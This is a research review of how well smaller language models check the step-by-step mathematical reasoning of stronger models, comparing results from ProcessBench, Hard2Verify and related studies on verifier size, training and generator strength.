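# Smaller models as step verifiers for stronger reasoning models

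## What a step verifier does and what "smaller" means

A step verifier is an AI model that reads a solution and judges each step as correct or incorrect. The solutions come from large language models, which write out their reasoning on hard problems line by line before answering. An error in one step usually invalidates the steps after it, and a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Most research on step verifiers uses mathematics, because mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps and people mostly agree on whether a step is correct.

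The model that writes the reasoning is called the policy, or generator. A verifier can be stronger than the policy or about as strong. The harder case is a verifier that is smaller or less capable than the policy it judges.

### One wrong solution, three verifiers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step labelling with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose that a policy writes this invented attempt instead:

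1. Call the numerator x. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
2. Cross-multiply: 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7.
3. So x = 7.

Step 2 goes wrong, since 2 × 7 is 14. Here is what each kind of verifier might return (the scores are invented too).

| Verifier | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | The problem and the whole solution | One score: 0.10 |
| Process reward model | The problem and the steps so far | A score per step: 0.97, 0.10, 0.25 |
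| Generative verifier | The problem and the steps | Written checking ("2(3x − 7) is 6x − 14"), then verdicts: correct, incorrect, incorrect |

An *outcome verifier* gives one judgement on a whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early one to output the probability that a candidate solution is correct. They labelled the training solutions by final answer alone. These labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers, but some solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are labelled correct. In the fraction example, the low score is right but doesn't show that the error is in step 2.

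A *process reward model* (PRM) outputs a number for each step, usually the probability that the step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues built reads the solution in a single pass and makes a prediction at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, they multiply the step scores, which gives 0.97 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.02, for the fraction. The product also shrinks as steps are added, so a solution with twenty steps at 0.97 each scores only 0.54. Training a PRM requires step labels, and Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. A common substitute for human labels, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, is to sample continuations from a step and score the step by the share that reach the known answer.

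A *generative verifier* writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a step-level version in which the model first writes a critique of the step, then gives a score based on the problem, the steps so far and that critique. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as opposed to "no".

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The problem is to compute 0 raised to an enormous positive power. The candidate solution first states that the exponent is a huge positive integer, then uses the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, accepted the first step. It then wrote that the rule is true but the solution applies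 it backwards, since 0 is the base and not the exponent, and marked the second step and the conclusion as wrong.

In the fraction example, step 3 follows correctly from step 2, so whether to mark it incorrect too is a matter of convention. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to return a short note and a score of +1, 0 or −1 for every numbered step, and instructs it to give −1 to any later step that depends on a wrong one. Lightman and colleagues avoid the question by supervising only up to the first wrong step. A verifier that approves step 3 on its local logic therefore makes an error under *PRISM*'s convention but isn't tested on that step under Lightman and colleagues'.

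### Scoring a verifier

Four measures recur. "Positive" always means correct.

- True positive rate (TPR) = correct steps that the verifier accepts ÷ all correct steps
- True negative rate (TNR) = incorrect steps that the verifier rejects ÷ all incorrect steps
- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it stays close to the lower one. The same formulas apply to whole solutions as well as steps.

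If a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.20 checks 1,000 steps, of which 900 are correct, it accepts 855 of the correct steps and rejects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. That makes 875 right verdicts, a raw accuracy of 87.5%, but its balanced accuracy is 57.5% and its balanced F1 is 33%. The raw accuracy is high only because most steps are correct. A verifier that accepts everything would have a raw accuracy of 90%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0. The 87.5% verifier also does little useful filtering. Of the 65 steps it rejects, 45 are correct, and of the 935 it accepts, 80 are wrong, so filtering lowers the share of wrong steps only from 10% to 8.6%.

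Real data can be just as lopsided. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) tested on 1,152 human-labelled steps, of which 129 (11.2%) contain an error. Errors are rare partly because annotation stops at the first mistake, so each flawed solution contributes a run of good steps and only one bad one. A verifier that accepted every step would be 88.8% accurate on this data. In *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), annotators labelled every step and found 58% of them correct. The same verifier would be 58% accurate on that benchmark, so raw accuracy can differ by 30 points between datasets with no change in the verifier.

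Papers use "F1" for different scores, each valid but not comparable with the others. Ye and colleagues use the ordinary F1 from statistics, with errors as the positive class. ProcessBench, the field's most common test, reports balanced F1 as plain "F1". It contains 3,400 solutions from 12 models, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. For the invented verifier above, balanced F1 is 33%, while ordinary F1 is 24% with errors as the positive class and 93% with correct steps as the positive class.

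ProcessBench also sets a different task, *first-error identification*, in which the verifier must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. On this task, TPR is the share of error-free solutions that the verifier passes, and TNR is the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly identifies the first wrong step. A verifier gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it misidentifies that step, so scores can fall well below 50%.

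### What counts as weaker

Studies of weak verifiers mix three senses of "weak". A verifier may have fewer *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model (a "4B" model has about 4 billion). It may have lower *solving ability*, meaning that it solves fewer problems correctly on its own. Or it may use less *computation per check*, for instance by giving only a label when another verifier would write a page of reasoning first.

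The three do not always move together, as results from Pandit and colleagues show. Human mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, mostly for open-ended Olympiad-level problems. On these steps gpt-oss-20B, a small model trained for long reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 75.2%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model more than three times its size, reached 56.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached 54.3%. The Llama model's balanced F1 was 18.4%, which together with its balanced accuracy implies that one of its two rates, TPR and TNR, was roughly 98% and the other roughly 10%. Since Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accept nearly everything, the 10% must be its TNR, meaning that it accepted about nine in ten wrong steps.

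Some of that gap comes from computation rather than size. The gpt-oss model's balanced F1 fell from 70.9% at its highest reasoning setting to 59.7% at its lowest, which is still more than double the 72B model's 26.4%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects how the models were built and what they can solve.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how well a model solves problems. In a table compiled in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solves 50.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The larger Llama-3.1-70B solves 13.3%, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which specializes in mathematics, solves 23.3%.

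Training a model specifically to check also confounds comparisons of size. Fan and colleagues trained a 4B reasoning model this way, raising its ProcessBench score from 60.3% to 85.2%, above the 78.3% of a 72B PRM. The 4B model also writes out its checking and the 72B model does not, so the two differ in size, training and computation. A cleaner comparison keeps the weights fixed. Before any training to check, the instruction-tuned 4B model scored 47.5% when it gave only labels and 63.8% when it reasoned first, which made its outputs about 38 times as long.

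The makers of closed models like GPT-5 do not publish parameter counts, so a claim that a verifier is "weaker than GPT-5" has to be based on how well the models solve problems or how much they cost to run.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers test verifiers in three ways. They can give a verifier fixed solutions with known labels and count how often it agrees with the labels. They can sample N solutions to each problem from a policy and keep the one the verifier scores highest, which is called *best-of-N* selection. The improvement over the policy alone is the verifier gain. Or they can train a policy with the verifier's scores as its reward and then test the policy.

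Judging fixed solutions measures checking skill most directly. Best-of-N is closer to practical use, but the policy's samples limit what any verifier can show. In one comparison by Fan and colleagues, with eight samples per problem from a 7B policy, at least one sample was right 78.1% of the time. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier, got 67.8%, so a perfect verifier could add at most about ten points. Policy training is the most demanding test, because the policy changes in response to the verifier's scores.

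The three can disagree. *SAPO* (2026) presents a method that alternates between improving a small policy and its verifier, and reports that over several rounds the verifiers got better at predicting step labels while their best-of-N accuracy got worse. Rahman and colleagues trained a 14B model as a verifier in two versions, one that gives bare step labels and one that explains each label. The bare version scored higher on ProcessBench, 67.5% to 65.7%, but the explaining version worked better as a reward for training a 7B policy. The policy trained with it averaged 41.1% on three competition-style tests, against 34.0% with bare labels. The verifier was larger than the policy, so this result is evidence about how the tests relate, not about small verifiers. I would not use a ProcessBench score to predict what happens in training.

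Studies also differ in what they label, and many label whole solutions instead of steps, often by checking the final answer. On the same 200 solutions, Pandit and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20B at 83.9% balanced accuracy for whole solutions, 75.2% for steps and 46.1% for first-error identification. Whole solutions are the easiest to score well on, because flagging any step of a flawed solution counts as correct, even if that step was fine. Below, "step-level" results use a label for each step, and "solution-level" results use a single label for the whole solution.

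### Why use a smaller verifier at all

The usual reason to use a smaller verifier is to save computation. Best-of-N with 64 samples requires checking 64 solutions for every question, and policy training can require checking millions. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore tests whether a smaller verifier can match a larger one. Without training, 4B and 1.7B verifiers did no better than an 8B policy checking its own work. But a small verifier doesn't have to decide every case. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a weak verifier's score determines whether to accept an answer, reject it or pass it to a strong verifier. If the weak scores are well calibrated, the best rule is to accept high scores, reject low ones and pass on the middle. Calibration alone is not enough, because a verifier that scores every answer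 0.9 when 90% of answers are right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The other reason is supervision. Human experts cannot check every solution that a policy writes during training, and when the policy is the strongest model available, any other model that checks it is weaker by definition. Whether that can work depends on how much easier checking is than solving. Cobbe and colleagues considered verification the simpler task in general. Pandit and colleagues noticed that models better at solving hard problems were roughly better at verifying too, and suggested that checking may require some baseline of solving ability.

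How does step-checking accuracy change as the verifier shrinks and the policy gets stronger? Do verifiers fail mainly on problems they could not solve themselves? If so, a small verifier would be least reliable on the problems where a stronger policy most needs checking.

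## How step-checking accuracy changes with the verifier's size

Researchers measure the effect of a verifier's size by giving the same solutions to verifiers of several sizes. The comparison is cleanest within one model family, because models in a family share most of their training recipe. In 2024, larger verifiers from the same family were nearly always better. Much of that advantage disappeared in later tests on Olympiad-level proofs by stronger generators. On those proofs, a verifier's model generation and its training in long reasoning seem to matter more than its parameter count.

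### Larger verifiers did better in 2024

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers from three open Google models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Gemma-2 9B. At each size they made one verifier that outputs a score, one that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct, and one that writes out its checking before answering. They trained them all on grade-school word problems and tested them on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. All three types improved with model size, both at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and at picking answers in best-of-N.

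This is only indirect evidence about steps, because the labels cover whole solutions. Size is also mixed up with model generation, since the 9B model is from a newer release than the other two. Training could outweigh general capability here. The small Gemma verifiers that wrote out their checking beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that the researchers prompted, but did not train, to judge solutions.

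Later that year, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released *ProcessBench*, a benchmark with step labels. It has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters generated the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error with a reference solution at hand, and a label counted only if three of at most five annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions in this process, which they acknowledge may have removed some especially hard problems.

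Step labels matter more as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues prompted ordinary language models to name the first wrong step and took a majority vote over eight attempts. The table gives balanced F1 for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | Sizes | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four collections |
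|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 8B → 70B | 13.1 → 52.2 | 12.6 → 20.0 | 11.1 → 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B → 70B | 10.9 → 74.9 | 1.6 → 41.0 | 5.1 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2 | 7B → 72B | 8.4 → 67.6 | 12.1 → 40.2 | 13.6 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | 36.5 → 76.2 | 27.4 → 52.2 | 32.6 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B → 72B | 26.8 → 65.8 | 12.7 → 31.7 | 19.9 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B → 32B | 14.3 → 68.9 | 1.8 → 46.3 | 6.7 → 56.1 |

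The largest model beats the smallest by 18 to 49 points on average, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that error identification improves with size within a family. The one exception is among the middle sizes, where Qwen2.5-14B (52.2) outscored Qwen2.5-32B (49.3).

Size also helps less on harder problems. In every family, the gap between the smallest and largest model is narrower on Omni-MATH (7 to 45 points) than on GSM8K (39 to 64 points). If that trend continued, size would help even less on problems harder than Omni-MATH.

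Two other factors already mattered about as much as size. One was reasoning training. QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, averaged 71.5, 22 points above Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size, and 10 points above Qwen2.5-72B.

The quality of the training labels also affects accuracy. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained several 7B PRMs on different data. The PRM trained on an open dataset that labels steps by sampling continuations reached 28.9 on ProcessBench. A larger dataset of the same kind gave 40.1, labels from a 72B model acting as judge gave 46.5, and human labels gave 56.5. This difference of nearly 28 points between models of the same size is about as large as the gain from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B.

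ProcessBench was still in use in September 2026, and step labels still had a large effect on scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall score and attributes this to the large number of step labels used to train it.

The size of the model that produces the labels seems to matter less. Rahman and colleagues trained a 14B PRM on labels from either a 14B or a 32B model. With a single check per solution, the PRM scored 61.8 when trained on the smaller model's labels and 63.9 when trained on the larger model's. With several checks combined, the scores were 65.1 and 67.5. The labellers came from different Qwen generations, so the gap of about two points may not be due to size.

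### Hard2Verify: harder problems and a stricter rule

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that were already modest by 2025. Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test verifiers on solutions from the strongest models of the time. They took 80 problems from ten recent contest sets, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, and the shortlists of problems proposed for earlier IMOs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step proof for every problem without tools. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total.

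Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the steps with access to the official solutions. Each label went through three rounds of review. An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review. About 78% of the material is open-ended, with no short final answer to check, compared with 10% of ProcessBench. A verifier therefore gains little from having memorized an answer.

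The labelling rule counts a step as correct only if its content is right, it follows from earlier steps and the solution justifies it adequately. If a step uses a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold. A step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, as under *PRISM*'s convention. The verifiers' prompt includes the same rule.

This rule changes what the scores measure. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct and 158 contain an error. The 780 incorrect steps are therefore 158 first errors and 622 later steps, most of which are presumably wrong because of the first error.

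- **Carrying errors forward is most of the task.** Suppose a verifier caught every first error but accepted all later steps because their local logic was fine. Its TNR would be only about 20%, and its balanced accuracy could not exceed 60%.
- **Mistakes come in clusters.** A flawed solution has about five incorrect steps on average. Missing the first error can cost a verifier all five, and catching it can earn all five. The benchmark therefore contains less independent evidence than 1,860 labels suggest.
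- **The rule may disadvantage PRMs.** Some PRM training data contains no steps after the first error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, for example, deleted those steps from the data for their early PRMs. A PRM trained this way has never learned what score to give a step that follows from a mistake.

### Size within model families

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, of which 23 were language models prompted to check each step and six were PRMs. These are the step-level results for four families, in percent.

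| Family | Size | Balanced accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 48.8 | 84.4 | 13.2 |
| | 14B | 60.5 | 88.3 | 32.6 |
| | 72B | 56.0 | 96.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B | 57.6 | 87.1 | 28.0 |
| | 72B | 55.8 | 89.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 65.3 | 93.0 | 37.6 |
| | 14B | 65.5 | 94.2 | 36.8 |
| | 32B | 64.0 | 91.9 | 36.0 |
| | 235B | 72.6 | 97.4 | 47.7 |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 75.2 | 93.1 | 57.3 |
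| | 120B | 78.1 | 94.5 | 61.7 |

Parameter count explains little here. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are within 1.5 points of each other, and the largest scores lowest. At a balanced accuracy near 65%, the standard error would be about one point if all the steps were independent. Errors are clustered, so the standard error is larger than that, and there is no detectable difference between the three models.

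In the Qwen2.5 family, the 14B model is 11.6 points more accurate than the 7B model, but the 72B model scores lower than the 14B one. The only other large gain is 8.6 points, from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-235B. A sixfold increase in size adds 2.9 points in the gpt-oss family. In the PRM family, accuracy falls slightly as size increases.

That last gain may not be due to size. The 235B model is a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of the network is active for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 22 billion of its parameters are active at a time, fewer than the 32 billion in Qwen3-32B. Another Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, with 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active, reached 70.7%, which is within two points of the 235B model and almost seven points above the 32B model.

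Reasoning training and model generation explain more of the difference in accuracy than size does. Qwen3-8B beats Qwen2.5-7B by 16 points and Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger, by 9 points. Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, reached 56.2%, while the reasoning models o4-mini and o3 reached 74.9% and 78.7%. Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters and no long reasoning, reached 61.8%, lower than Qwen3-8B.

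The table isn't enough to separate these two explanations, because the newer models are mostly the same ones that reason at length, and Pandit and colleagues ran all the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Neither explanation is sufficient. GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 model with more than 70 billion parameters, reached only 57.4%. gpt-oss-20B beat both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about 10 points, although all three are reasoning models from 2025, so training details must matter too. gpt-oss-20B also beat Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model running with its reasoning mode on, by 4.6 points.

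### The fall from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify also includes first-error identification, the task ProcessBench uses, so the same verifier can be scored on both benchmarks. The scores are balanced F1.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |

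Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best PRM on ProcessBench, but its score fell 41 points on Hard2Verify. There it accepted 56% of the fully correct solutions and found the first error in 28% of the flawed ones. It still did much better than Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model of the same size, so training to check steps helped even on the harder benchmark.

The Qwen2.5 rows are the most direct evidence on size. The 72B model leads the 7B model by almost 29 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 points on Hard2Verify. The ProcessBench figures use eight votes and the Hard2Verify figures use one answer, but this small difference in procedure is unlikely to account for a change this large. A plausible explanation is a floor effect, in which the errors in Hard2Verify are too subtle for any model in the family to detect, so the largest scores about the same as the smallest.

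Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger generators, more open-ended proofs and a stricter standard of justification than ProcessBench, so the 41-point drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Size comparisons on this task are also fragile. The percentages for the two Qwen2.5-Math PRMs fit a set of 100 solutions (18 correct and 82 flawed) instead of the full 200. If so, the 72B PRM leads the 7B PRM (37.3 to 32.5) because it correctly judged two more of the correct solutions and two more of the flawed ones.

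The gap between larger and smaller verifiers also depends on the prompt. Pandit and colleagues asked language models either to identify the first error directly or to give a verdict on every step, with the first "incorrect" taken as the first error. With the direct question, gpt-oss-120B led gpt-oss-20B by 15 points of balanced F1. With verdicts on every step, the lead shrank to 7 points because the smaller model improved more. Other verifiers got worse, including Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

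### How weak verifiers fail

Weak verifiers fail on Hard2Verify mainly by accepting almost every step. Pandit and colleagues ranked the 23 language models by balanced F1 and found that, from strongest to weakest, the share of incorrect steps rejected (TNR) falls towards 0, while the share of correct steps accepted (TPR) rises towards 1. GPT-5 accepts 94% of correct steps and rejects 79% of incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 accepts 98% and rejects 14%, close to the figures for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all 23 models, TPR varies by 14 percentage points and TNR by 69.

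This type of failure makes a verifier nearly useless as a filter. In Hard2Verify, 42% of all steps are wrong. Among the steps a verifier accepts, the share that are wrong works out to about 14% for GPT-5, 25% for gpt-oss-20B, 33% for Qwen3-32B and 40% for Llama-3.3-70B, so keeping only the steps Llama accepts is hardly better than keeping them all.

Pandit and colleagues found that the steps Seed-OSS-36B wrongly accepted tended to be incomplete arguments. On a problem from the IMO 2023 shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning the gap. On a 2024 shortlist problem, Claude Sonnet 4 split its proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS accepted that too. Neither step contains a wrong calculation, so a verifier has to notice what is missing. This may be why models that can spot a bad calculation still accept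 fluent proofs by strong generators.

The pattern is less clear among the smallest verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B rejects 16% of correct steps and 13% of incorrect ones, so it does about as well as random guessing. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 52% of correct steps and 75% of incorrect ones, which is worse than random.

Not all small verifiers accept too much. UniversalPRM-7B has a TNR of 48%, the highest of the six PRMs and higher than Qwen3-32B's 36%, but its TPR is only 80%. Its balanced accuracy of 64.2% roughly matches Qwen3-32B's, although it outputs only a score and Qwen3-32B reasons at length.

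### Whole proofs in 2026

A newer comparison found a smaller gap between small and large verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones: gpt-oss at 20B and 120B, and Qwen3.5 at 35B and 122B. It used three existing datasets of Olympiad-level problems with proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. For datasets graded from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. Each verifier gave one verdict on the whole proof, so the results are solution-level.

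They ran every verifier three times with each of three prompts. They measured balanced accuracy and *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which all three runs with the same prompt gave the same verdict.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting, a gap Naik and colleagues describe as about 10 points. Size didn't determine the order among the open models, since Qwen3.5-35B was less accurate than the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

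The gap is similar for comparable models on Hard2Verify, where gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B both trail GPT-5 by about 6 points on whole solutions but by 11 and 8 points on individual steps. Agreement on whole solutions therefore somewhat overstates a small verifier's ability to check steps.

As on Hard2Verify, the small models do worse mainly because they accept more flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative", but in this report "positive" means correct, so accepting flawed proofs lowers TNR. The small models' TNR is on average 13.3 points lower than the closed models', while the two groups' TPRs differ by only 1.1 points. These figures imply an average gap in balanced accuracy of 6 or 7 points, so the 11-point gap between Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3.1 Pro separates the extremes of the range.

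The gap in self-consistency is larger, up to about 25 points. Even the least consistent closed model leads the most consistent open model by about 7.6 points. On one of the datasets, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 76.8% of proofs, even with its best prompt. Averaging balanced accuracy over runs hides this inconsistency, which matters to anyone who checks each proof only once. Consistency alone doesn't make a verifier good, since one that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent.

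The choice of prompt had a larger effect than the choice of model. A prompt that demands strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at its high reasoning setting, because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. A ranking of verifiers by size may therefore partly reflect which models the prompt suits. Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that help small models, and narrowed the gap further.

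### No scaling law for step checking

In other areas of machine learning, researchers fit *scaling laws*, curves that predict a model's performance from its size. A search found no published study that does this for step-checking accuracy. The nearest results from 2026 cover two or three verifier sizes each and measure something other than step accuracy.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) used Qwen3 models as verifiers without extra training. With 128 samples per problem, best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems rose with verifier size, from 62.2% with the 0.6B model to 68.0% with the 1.7B model and 79.0% with the 4B model.

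The gains from increasing verifier size seem to shrink as verifiers get larger. *LongR* (2026) uses a fixed verifier's scores to train policies that reason over long texts. Its trained 8B policy scored 34.6 with a 1.7B verifier, 36.2 with a 4B verifier and 36.8 with a 32B verifier. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) used an outcome verifier's scores to weight a vote among 16 sampled answers. Accuracy on 184 hard problems rose from 53.4% to 57.6%, a difference of about eight problems, when a 32B verifier replaced a 7B one, but the two verifiers also came from different Qwen generations.

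These results suggest that accuracy rises steeply up to a few billion parameters and slowly after that, but they come from different tasks and can't be joined into one curve. The Hard2Verify scores don't form a single curve either. Balanced accuracy rises by about 1.1 points per doubling of size from gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B. It rises by 11.6 points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B, then falls by 4.4 points at Qwen2.5-72B. It falls by 1.3 points from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B.

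A proper fit of accuracy against verifier size would need at least five or six sizes of one model family, with the same training and the same amount of reasoning per check. It would also need step labels on solutions of several difficulties, because size affected accuracy very differently on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify.

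## How the generator's strength changes what a verifier catches

To measure the effect of the generator alone, researchers have to keep the verifier and the problems fixed and change only the model that writes the solutions. Comparing results on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify doesn't isolate this effect, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. In controlled comparisons, verifiers still accept most correct solutions, but they miss far more of a strong generator's errors than a weak one's.

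### Fifteen models checking each other

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same 15 models as generators and as verifiers. Fourteen are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other is GPT-4o, which is closed. They tested the models on 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME; 1,196 college-level knowledge questions; and 901 language-reasoning problems, including logic questions about short passages and graduate-level science questions.

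1. Every model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The share that reached the right answer is the model's solving ability, which ranks the models from weakest to strongest.
2. For each model and problem, Zhou and colleagues kept eight of the 64 solutions, four right and four wrong if the model had produced enough of each.
3. Every model judged all of these solutions, including its own. It wrote out its checking and then gave one verdict on the whole solution.

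Each verifier gives about 533,000 verdicts (4,444 problems × 15 generators × 8 solutions). The results are at the solution level, and the labels depend only on the final answer. This labeling affects TPR more than TNR, because a solution with a wrong answer always contains a wrong step.

Comparing generators on all the problems would be misleading, because a weak generator fails on easy and hard problems alike, while a strong one fails mostly on hard ones. Verifiers could miss more of the strong generator's errors just because the problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and TPR only on problems that every generator got right at least once. They also drew one solution per problem from each generator, so that each contributed the same number, and averaged the results over eight random draws.

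The results form a 15-by-15 grid for each of the three subjects, with verifiers as rows and generators as columns. The true positive rate (the share of correct solutions accepted) is mostly above 0.7 and approaches 1 as the generator gets stronger. The true negative rate (the share of wrong solutions rejected) drops sharply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern holds in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers.

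A drop of that size makes the verifier's approval almost no evidence that a solution is correct. Approval multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR). Since TPR can't exceed 1, that factor is at most 3.1 when Qwen2.5-72B approves a solution by Llama-3.1-8B and at most 1.2 when it approves one by Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with other verifiers and prompts. TNR also fell as the generator got stronger for Qwen3-235B and for two Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on, although the fall appears to be smaller for the reasoning models. It fell both when they told Qwen2.5-72B to check step by step and when they told it to solve the problem first and compare answers.

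This design is vulnerable to mistakes in the answer key, which would exaggerate the fall in TNR. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, every correct solution to it is labelled wrong, so the problem easily passes the filter for TNR. A strong generator writes more of these mislabelled solutions, and a verifier that correctly accepts them gets a lower TNR. But for this to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, about three quarters of the Qwen3-32B solutions labelled wrong would have to be correct. Answer-key mistakes may account for part of the drop, but surely not most of it.

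### Why a strong generator's errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of error each generator makes. In one of their examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. On the same problem, GPT-4o stated early on that both numbers must be odd, which leaves out the case where both are 2, and then calculated 25/36 without further error. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the faulty claim in its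 own words. It didn't fail because it couldn't solve the problem, since it had solved it while checking Llama-3.1-8B's solution.

To test the explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradiction, a mistake in basic arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. The share of these solutions with a surface error fell as the generator's solving ability rose.

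This only partly supports the explanation. It shows that stronger generators make fewer surface errors, but not that verifiers reject weak generators' solutions because of those errors. A more direct test would compare TNR on wrong solutions with and without surface errors. If surface errors were the whole explanation, TNR within each group would be about the same for every generator.

The measurement is also a concern because it relies on GPT-4.1-mini to find errors. If GPT-4.1-mini overlooks contradictions in fluent solutions, it will find fewer of them in strong generators' work even if they are just as common there. The larger GPT-4.1 was one of the verifiers that accepted nearly every step on Hard2Verify.

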